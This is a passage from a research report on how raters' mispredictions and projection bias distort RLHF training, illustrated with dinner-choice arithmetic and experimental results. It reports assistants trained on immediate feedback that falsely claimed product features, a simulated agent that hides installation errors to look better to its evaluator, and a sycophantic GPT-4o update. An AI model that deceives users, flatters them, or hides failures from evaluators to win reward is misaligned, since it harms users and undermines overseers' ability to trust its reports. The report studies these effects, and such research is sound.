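The table gives the share of requests for which the assistant suggests the stew, if the starting model suggests each dinner half the time.

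| λ | Trained on accurate labels | Trained on the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 0.01% |

A λ of 0.02 is not unusually small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reported the best human ratings with values of about 0.01 to 0.02. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested values from 0.1 down to 0.002 in a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, and the smallest value performed best on the study's separate "gold" rating.

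These values aren't strictly comparable with the example, because only the ratio of reward to λ matters, and developers may scale their rewards differently. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Real training also rarely reaches the ideal policy that the formula describes. The table shows which way and how strongly training pushes, but it doesn't predict how a particular assistant will behave.

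Optimisation has this effect on any majority, whether or not the raters are biased. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that if 51% of raters prefer one response, maximising the reward without a penalty leads the model to give that response every time. They are concerned that minority opinions disappear. In the dinner example, the outvoted raters are also right about tomorrow. A method that reproduced the raters' shares exactly would preserve the minority's view but still suggest the stew only 45% of the time.

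Real assistants choose among many possible responses, and Shapira and colleagues give a general condition for when training makes a trait more common. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that have the trait. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/λ) among responses with the trait, m₀ the average among those without it, and Z the average over all responses. Training to the optimum changes the share by

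p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under a strong penalty, this condition reduces to responses with the trait having a higher average reward than those without it. In the dinner example, the trait would be that a response suits the user's present state.

When the penalty is weaker, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average. Suppose every stew suggestion scores 1, while 99% of salad suggestions score 0.8 and the other 1% score 1.5, perhaps because they vividly describe how unappealing a heavy meal would be. If the starting model suggests each dinner equally often, training at a λ of 0.2 reduces the share of salads to 33%. Training at a λ of 0.1 raises it to 62%, because the policy concentrates on the few high-scoring salad suggestions. Someone who audited only the average rewards would expect the share to fall in both cases,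 because salad suggestions score lower on average than stew suggestions.

The starting model matters too, through the factor p(1 − p). If it never suggests the salad, training can't make it more likely to. In the example with the expensive stew, a starting model that suggests the salad 1% of the time would suggest it about 6% of the time after training at a λ of 0.1, compared with 86% for a starting model that was evenly split. A low starting rate gives less protection when the penalty is weaker. At a λ of 0.02, the model that started at 1% would end up suggesting the salad 99% of the time.

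Shapira and colleagues also trace the average reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between a response with the trait and one without it can create a difference in average reward between the two groups. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the population's choices, the sign of the difference depends on the average log-odds in these comparisons. A response that wins with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the model fits imperfectly, as it does when the pool mixes raters in different states, the average guarantees the sign only if it exceeds an allowance for the fitting error.

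A response can win most of its comparisons and still get a lower reward than its competitors get on average. Suppose a salad suggestion wins 57% of its comparisons with each of nine stew recipes and 5% of those with a tenth. If each recipe comes up equally often, the salad wins 52% overall. But its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, because the heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the stew recipes have the higher average reward. How often raters choose the response that suits their present state therefore doesn't reliably predict what training will do.

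Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification step on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Because the model was following instructions, this share describes the reward models' preferences, not how often a model would agree without being told to.

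They then used best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This method has no λ, and a larger N optimizes the reward more strongly. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward models had favoured it and less common on the others. The reward measured beforehand on a different model's responses thus predicted the direction of the change.

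The same selection would amplify the error in the dinner example. If the starting model suggests the salad in one response out of ten and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the alternatives, picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses would produce the salad 81% of the time. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because the salad is chosen whenever it appears among the 16.

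## Training experiments with evaluators who misjudge the future

The dinner calculations assume a reward model that fits its labels exactly and a policy that reaches the optimum. Only experiments can show whether evaluators' mistakes about the future still affect a model after real training. Liang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, using the simulated shoppers mentioned earlier. It traces the effect of a mistaken forecast from the rating to the trained assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't test projection bias, because the shoppers were wrong about facts rather than about their own tastes.

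### Foresight and hindsight

In the framework of Liang and colleagues, a user consults an assistant, acts on the answer and then lives with the result. Her utility U is the discounted sum of the rewards she receives after the consultation, given her preferences θ. An evaluator can judge the assistant before or after those rewards arrive, which gives two different quantities:

foresight value = average of U(outcome; θ) over the outcomes the user expects

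hindsight value = average of U(outcome; θ) over the outcomes a world model predicts

The world model simulates what happens after the user acts. In these experiments, it is a language model, and the evaluator sees one of its simulated outcomes before giving a rating.

Foresight ratings depend on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant's words influence those expectations, so training on these ratings rewards the assistant for making the user too optimistic. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt, a glowing description of a product doesn't change the simulated outcome. The world model may still be inaccurate, but exaggerating doesn't raise the assistant's reward.

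Both definitions use the same θ, so in the notation of the projection formula, poor foresight is an error about c, not u. The framework gives the user an internal state, which Liang and colleagues say could include her emotions, but her rewards depend only on events, her actions and θ.

They also prove that longer hindsight brings an evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who has seen everything that follows. If hindsight covers N steps and γ is the discount factor, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.9, this limit falls from 9 times the range at N = 0 to about 0.05 times at N = 50. The proof takes the rewards as given, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who sees the whole outcome and misjudges how much she will like it.

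### A shop assistant that exaggerates

In the main setting, a customer shops for one of ten kinds of product, such as a television or a dishwasher. The shop offers three options, each with a price and eight features. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and otherwise wants to pay as little as possible. The assistant can see a table of all the features, but the customer can't. Some features are listed as unspecified, so an honest assistant sometimes has to say it doesn't know. The other two settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, have the same structure.

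A customer's true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if she pays $950 for a dishwasher when the cheapest suitable one costs $770, her utility is 0.81.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B generated all the training labels. It played a customer who talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service was better. With immediate feedback, it made this comparison at the end of the conversations. With partial hindsight, it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement, and with oracle hindsight, it was given the full information. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training.

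Liang and colleagues tested the language model as a substitute for human raters on ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching all ten.

The experiments used two smaller models as assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and trained them in two main ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the RLHF steps described earlier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Its loss is still the Bradley–Terry loss, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward r.

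*BA-DPO* (2026) proves that, even without a separate reward model, the part of a bias that all annotators share can become part of the reward implied by the trained policy. Differences between annotators can't, because the policy has no input that identifies who gave a label.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

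| Method | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, because no other outcome scores below zero. Llama-3-8B showed the same divergence when it recommended restaurants and courses.

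In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two of the three televisions could, and the table had no 3D information for the third, which was priced at $953. An assistant trained on immediate feedback said that all three could, and the customer bought the $953 model. An assistant trained with partial hindsight said that the $953 model's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended one for $1,475.

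PPO with immediate feedback lowered true utility significantly more than DPO did. That would fit the idea that optimisation amplifies errors in the labels, since under PPO the assistant keeps producing new responses and can find ones that exploit the reward model. But the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Training on immediate shopping feedback also lowered accuracy outside shopping. Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after this training. After training with hindsight feedback, it was 0.58.

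Partial hindsight also let some false claims go unnoticed, because the customer learned only about the item she had bought. In one case, an assistant trained this way said a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 one also had them. The customer got what she needed, so the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained assistants on 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked one of the assistants questions and decided whether to buy. The assistants' answers had been generated in advance. Participants immediately rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating,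 and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a company that compared them by ratings at the end of the chat would have found no reason to prefer either. Yet customers of the first assistant returned nearly two thirds of their purchases. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005) but not for the first (p = 0.47).

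The differences in hindsight ratings and utility were highly significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because there were only ten scenarios, and the ten people in each group who shared a scenario drew on the same prepared answers. But the hindsight-trained assistant's advantage was consistent across scenarios, so a few unusual products don't explain it.

The assistant had misled these shoppers about what they were getting, whereas a coat buyer with projection bias misjudges how much they will want the coat. The shoppers' requirements, such as 8K resolution or 3D films, couldn't have changed between the two ratings because the experimenters had assigned them. The experiment also didn't vary anyone's hunger, mood or fatigue.

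It therefore shows, more generally, that when evaluators rate advice before seeing its result and their forecasts err in a consistent direction, training can carry the error into the assistant's behaviour. Projection bias also produces consistent errors of this kind, so it could plausibly have the same effect, but nothing here measures whether it does or by how much.

The fall in utility to −0.71 is also a poor guide to the possible harm from projection, because the assistant caused the shoppers' errors and training rewarded it for causing more of them. An assistant can't change how full a diner is when she has just had lunch, though it could learn to suggest dinners that appeal to full people.

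### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also misjudge what an AI system has already done, because they see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case. The evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. She then chooses between two logs by the average return she expects under that belief. With unlimited data, standard RLHF learns how good each sequence of events looks to her and trains the policy to look good.

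Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more than an optimal policy would, and looks better as a result. In overjustification, the policy reduces how much she underestimates its performance, but performs worse as a result. They prove that, if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must do at least one of these when compared with an optimal policy that doesn't look optimal.

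In their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, or −6 if the agent also hides the error. An honest log reveals the failure, so she scores it −5. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. She scores the empty log 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, so the agent gets a higher score for hiding the error than for reporting it. She would score the honest log higher only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

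Too much suspicion can lead RLHF to favour unwanted output. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log the user would rather not read. RLHF favours the log if she suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation, but favours skipping the installation if she trusts silence too readily. Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents in both examples. The levels of trust at which behaviour switched matched their calculations exactly in the first example and, with four exceptions, in the second.

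They also built the evaluator's belief into the reward model. When they specified that belief correctly, the agent learned the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, several reward functions fit the labels. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so collecting more comparisons cannot determine how much worse the user finds suppression when the installation works. Projection bias creates a similar ambiguity when α is unknown.

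Lang and colleagues explicitly assume a "stateless" human, whose judgments don't depend on mood or any other internal condition. Liang and colleagues add that in this work the user's utility covers only the interaction, not what happens to her afterwards.

Some errors affect judgments about future events but not judgments about past ones. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that a false belief about how the world works distorts a person's demonstrations, because she has to plan them, but not her comparison of two sequences that have already happened. That holds only if she can see both sequences in full. A rater comparing two dinner plans for tomorrow has to predict how each would go, so a false belief can distort her comparison too.

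### Beliefs about the system in training

Evaluators may also imagine what the AI system would do after the behaviour they see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If a labeller chooses it because they wrongly believe the trained car will drive perfectly, the car may learn to take the cliff road and fall off.

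Their preference model is a Bradley–Terry formula in which each action's value depends on how the labeller believes the system will behave afterwards. In a simplified setting with noiseless labels, they prove that a labeller who misjudges the value of one action by δ lowers the trained policy's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). Their simulation used a discount factor γ of 0.7, which makes the limit about 3.3δ.

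The simulation trained an agent to cross a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random with some probability, and a simulated labeller had a correct or incorrect belief about that probability. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 if the labeller knew this and 3.47 if the labeller thought the probability was 0.5. When the probability really was 0.5, the average return was −7.36 with a correct labeller and −8.45 with one who thought it was 0. But the correct belief didn't always lead to a higher return. When the probability was 0.1, the average return was 3.11 with a labeller who thought it was 0 and 1.47 with a correct one.

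Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car that drove well, another a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive, all legal. Of 259 participants, 138 remained in the analysis after attention checks and a step to equalise the groups, and the analysis used only answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video.

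This is close to the experiment needed to study projection bias, because the researchers randomly varied something about the raters and measured the effect on their preferences. They intended to change beliefs about the car, and participants' written comments on its skills suggest that they succeeded. But a crash video may also make people anxious, and anxious people might favour caution whatever they think of the car. The study didn't measure anxiety, so it can't separate the effect of changed beliefs from that of a changed emotional state. Dandekar and colleagues also didn't train a model on these participants' labels, and the grid agents learned only from simulated labels.

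### Simulated people with known biases

Researchers were simulating biased people well before most of this work was about language models. Most of these simulations used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a person's actions to infer the rewards she is pursuing. The usual assumption is that she acts optimally apart from random noise.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) dropped that assumption for people with particular systematic biases. Later work cites their method as able to account for myopia and hyperbolic discounting, the formal model of present bias. The method requires the researcher to know which bias to look for.

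In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could learn the bias from data instead of assuming it. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. But behaviour alone can't determine what she wants, since Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable assumption about how the person plans.

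Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. In one version, they first gave the program some tasks along with the person's rewards. In another, they assumed that her behavior was close to optimal. Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But it required a neural network that only approximated planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

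One of their simulated people somewhat resembles a person with projection bias. This "naive" agent discounts hyperbolically and assumes that its later preferences will match its present ones. On the way to a large reward, it passes a smaller one, gives in to temptation and stays there. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The naive agent mispredicts its future preferences, as a full diner does, but this report calls its error unrecognized present bias because its preferences change when the smaller reward is close, not with a state like hunger.

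In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared eight kinds of bias, including optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness. They created each by changing one part of the standard equation for optimal planning, then measured how well a program could infer the simulated person's rewards. The program did badly when it treated the person's biases as random noise, sometimes worse than if it had made no inference at all. But when it modeled the bias correctly, seven of the eight biases made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths.

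A person who plans optimally may act the same way whatever she wants. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the program learned almost nothing about which set they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Their behaviour gave the program about as much information as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

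Chan and colleagues did not include projection bias, but the meal plans suggest that it could have the same effect. A diner without the bias who will be hungry tomorrow perceives a gap of 2 in favour of the stew whether she is hungry or full now. Her labels for that dinner reveal nothing about her tastes when full. With an α of 0.4, she perceives 2 when hungry and 0.8 when full. A developer who knew her α and her state at each rating could solve

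0.8 = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × g(full)

and find that g(full) is −1. The labels for a single dinner would then reveal her tastes in both states. In practice, developers seldom know either her α or how hungry she was.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have put raters into different states, collected their preference labels and trained a reward model on them. Several pieces of work come close.

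*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models feedback from people with hidden internal states. For instance, a reader's emotions may change as she reads a response, and her satisfaction at each point depends on them. The paper's algorithms are designed to maximise that satisfaction. This suits a reader who enjoys or dislikes the text itself, but the framework does not separately model a rater who judges a plan in one state and carries it out in another.

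*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated annotators over two working days. Their mood varied between periods, and their fatigue rose as they completed more annotations. The study aimed to choose the right annotator for each item and did not train a reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that only data on individual raters or controlled annotation experiments could show that raters' states change a model. They suggest comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could harm people who have experienced trauma.

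Hunger would be a relatively safe state to test first. An experiment could ask hungry and full people to compare dinner plans for an evening when all of them will be hungry, then train one reward model on each group's labels. If projection bias matters, the model trained on full people's labels should favor heavier dinners less than the other model does. The hungry group's labels would be a better benchmark than choices made that evening, which may also reflect present bias, as they did in Read and van Leeuwen's study when participants chose again just before receiving their snacks.

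The main obstacle is probably the number of labels. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each setting, which are easy to generate with a simulated customer but expensive to collect from people who have to skip lunch first. A language model could play the full diner, though its degree of projection bias (α) would depend on its training and instructions. Such a simulation could show how training affects a bias of known strength, but not how strong the bias is in the people who label data.

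## Evidence from annotation data and deployed assistants

Without an experiment that controls raters' hunger or fatigue, the closest evidence is indirect and comes from existing labels and products. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack any direct measure of a rater's state or of what the rater saw beforehand.

### Different scores for the same text

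If a rater's state affects her labels, she should sometimes score the same text differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which they counted as inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs, so the more consistent half of the annotators must have supplied at least about two thirds of all pairs.

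In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, both items had exactly the same prompt and reply, but their scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable attitude | 25 | 57% | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
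| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a moral judgment about insurrection leaders scored 63 and 85 |

A constructed preference depends on which consideration comes to mind. The annotator may have found the neutral reply balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

The percentages are rough because there are only 44 cases, and the true share in the first row could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. One annotator scored the greeting three times, which makes three pairs, so she alone may account for three cases. The percentages also describe only inconsistent pairs, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels lack a stable attitude behind them.

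Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases mainly by what the text was about. They put the greeting in the first row because it gives people little to have an opinion on. Nobody recorded the annotators' moods, and an annotator whose mood changed from one day to the next could have produced a case in either of the first two rows. State effects seem most plausible for constructed preferences, since tiredness or anger can change what comes to mind, but 32% is not an estimate of how common these effects are. Projection bias is a poor explanation for any of the examples, because the annotators were judging a text they had just read, not predicting a later experience.

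Inattention is a simpler explanation, particularly for the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, but an annotator can pass a check and lose concentration later.

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A state such as fatigue could cause this pattern if it made people both erratic and lenient. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetical, because an annotator who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never rate two versions of a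 request 15 points apart. Demographic, ideological and psychological differences between annotators explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the cause could be passing states, but it could equally be chance.

### Fatigue, mood and question order

The most direct evidence on fatigue comes from three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured their runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two annotators from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

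Runs of the same label may have grown longer because tired annotators stopped thinking about each text, but a change in the texts could have the same effect. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run would be 1.5 labels long. If one label came to make up 60% of the total and the others 20% each, the average would rise to 1.8 even if no annotator were tired.

Careless labelling would also affect a reward model differently from projection bias, because random clicks can shrink the learned gap between two dinners but never reverse it, whereas projection can make the worse dinner win. If a fifth of raters in the meal-plan example clicked at random and the rest judged accurately, the stew would win about 80% of comparisons instead of 88%, and the learned gap would shrink from 2 to 1.4.

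There is less evidence on mood. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* assumes that the link between happiness and performance found in studies of other kinds of work also holds for annotation. It cites psychological research suggesting that positive emotions widen the range of thoughts and actions people consider, while negative ones narrow it. Such an effect could plausibly change how annotators compare two plans, but the research doesn't show by how much.

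The measured effect of question order on labels is a useful comparison. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a study by Beck and others in which annotators classified 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after a question about offensive language. If the share of raters preferring one response fell by the same amount, the learned reward gap would change by about 0.3. An experiment on mood or fatigue would therefore have to keep task order constant, or researchers could mistake an effect of order for an effect of state.

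None of these studies compares labels from different times of day or collects annotators' predictions of what someone will want later. The counting experiment by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch is better evidence of how tiredness distorts predictions, even though its participants weren't labelling data for an AI system.

### Do reward models react to the user's state?

A reward model could learn to favour whatever suits a user's present state if her messages reveal it. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tested whether reward models respond to such information at all. They had GPT-4o answer 127 questions without any information about the user. They then scored the same answers with three public reward models, adding various descriptions of the user to the prompt. The table shows how far two of these descriptions moved the scores, in standard deviations.

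| Reward model | Distressed, anxious user | Driven, assertive user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

Two of the models lowered their scores by almost the same amount for both users, probably mostly because a description was present. Only ArmoRM's scores differed clearly between the two states.

The scores don't support Harry and colleagues' conclusion that an assistant trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn the opposite. If a reward model adds 0.76 to the score of every answer for a distressed user, the gaps between answers stay the same and so does the best policy. To find out whether a reward model favours what appeals to users in their present state, researchers would have to score at least two answers for each state and compare the gaps.

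The same paper is a source for the claim that people's states matter more than their stable traits. In its analysis of 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, 72 to 74% of the variation in the users' apparent psychology was between posts by the same person. But *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that this share includes measurement noise. The noise may be considerable, since the two methods of scoring the posts had an average correlation of only 0.06 when they measured the same characteristic.

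### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Ratings from users of a deployed assistant leave more room for projection than most paid annotation does. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows the risk of training on such ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

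In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback for GPT-4o's flattery. It later said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

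Tests before the release relied on the same kind of immediate approval. The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

Flattery explains this episode best. People enjoy agreement as they read it and can reward it without predicting anything. Missing information probably also contributed, since a user praised for a bad business plan may learn only later that it is bad.

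Projection bias might help explain approval of the angry and impulsive replies. Someone who is furious with her employer may like a harsh resignation letter because she assumes that next week she will still be glad she sent it. But neither statement reports what users thought of such replies after they had calmed down. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. If it asks the same users twice, it could find out whether those who were angry at the first rating change their minds more than the others.

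### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published data that come closer to comparing approval with regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain.

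To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was substantially below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, but it remained above average when users had adopted a false belief.

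Immediate approval and later regret therefore do seem to diverge, but Sharma and colleagues compared ratings from different conversations, not the same person's ratings before and after acting. The classifier also often relied on expressions of regret to recognise that harm had occurred, so it would tend to select dissatisfied users. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they missed anyone who later regretted the advice but didn't tell Claude in the same conversation.

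In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and some said the message didn't sound like them. A user who is upset when she sends a message may well overestimate how much she will agree with it later. But many of these messages led to arguments, rejection or blocking. A user who didn't foresee that reaction lacked information, and could regret the message even if her feelings about the relationship never changed. When the regret followed a bad reaction, missing information seems a better explanation than projection. A second rating the next morning, before the other person had answered, would be better evidence of projection.

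Flattery and missing information best explain why users continued to approve of conversations that left them with false beliefs. Claude most often contributed to these false beliefs by validating what the user already suspected or hoped. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs went on believing them, so they had no reason to regret the conversation. Asking them to rate the conversation again a week later would help only if they had learned the truth in the meantime.

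A reward model also doesn't automatically learn to favour what users approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and let the preference model pick the best. The share of disempowering picks changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. The AI grader sometimes classified very similar answers differently, so it could have missed a small effect.

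People act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and others in which participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues note that this randomised trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. This is another reason not to treat a user's willingness to take advice as proof that the advice was good for her, though it isn't evidence of regret.

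### AI judges and outdated preferences

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to judge responses. A language model doesn't get hungry, so it can't project its current hunger onto a choice about tomorrow's dinner. But it can have other biases, and *BiasScope* (2026) lists several, including a preference for detailed explanations even when they contain errors, and for concrete steps over more cautious answers.

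An AI judge might also copy projection bias from people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models imitate documented human behaviour even when that behaviour is a poor guide to what people prefer. A model trained on many examples of people choosing salad for the next day while full could learn to recommend salad to them, even though they will be hungry when they eat it.

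HorizonBench, the benchmark for which Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people about their everyday preferences, tests a related weakness. Each of its 4,245 questions comes with six months of conversation between a simulated user and an assistant. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model must then choose which of five replies suits her now, and one of the wrong replies suits her old preference.

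If a model's errors on such questions were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would be the outdated one. All 25 models in the main test exceeded this share, averaging 29.2%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly and chose the outdated reply in 31.1% of its errors. On questions about changed preferences, it therefore gave the outdated answer roughly 15% of the time, compared with 12% if its errors had been evenly spread.

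The excess is consistent but small. Models were only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty did not come from change. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations, which helps explain why ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. With only the relevant conversations, they scored 27% and 58%. When the researchers added to those conversations a sentence in which the user stated the change in preference, the scores rose to 49% and 69%. The models had the conversation about the new job in both cases, so forgetting can't explain the improvement. They had failed to infer what the new job meant for the user's preferences.

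People can often make this inference. At least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases, although their task was easier because they were shown the old preference and the user's messages about the event and didn't have to search through months of conversation.

The effect resembles projection bias because the models give an earlier preference too much weight and their advice suits a state the user has left, but the cause is different. A diner with projection bias knows that she will be hungry tomorrow and still underestimates how much she will want the stew. The models improved when they were given information about the change, so missing information explains more of their error. These results also can't be used to calculate an α, because the benchmark counts how often a model picks the old preference and doesn't measure whether its estimate lies partway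 between the old preference and the new one.

The failure would still matter if a developer used such a model as a judge, because the model would give higher scores to replies that served the user's old preference. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to serve that preference too. Giving the model a longer history wouldn't necessarily help.

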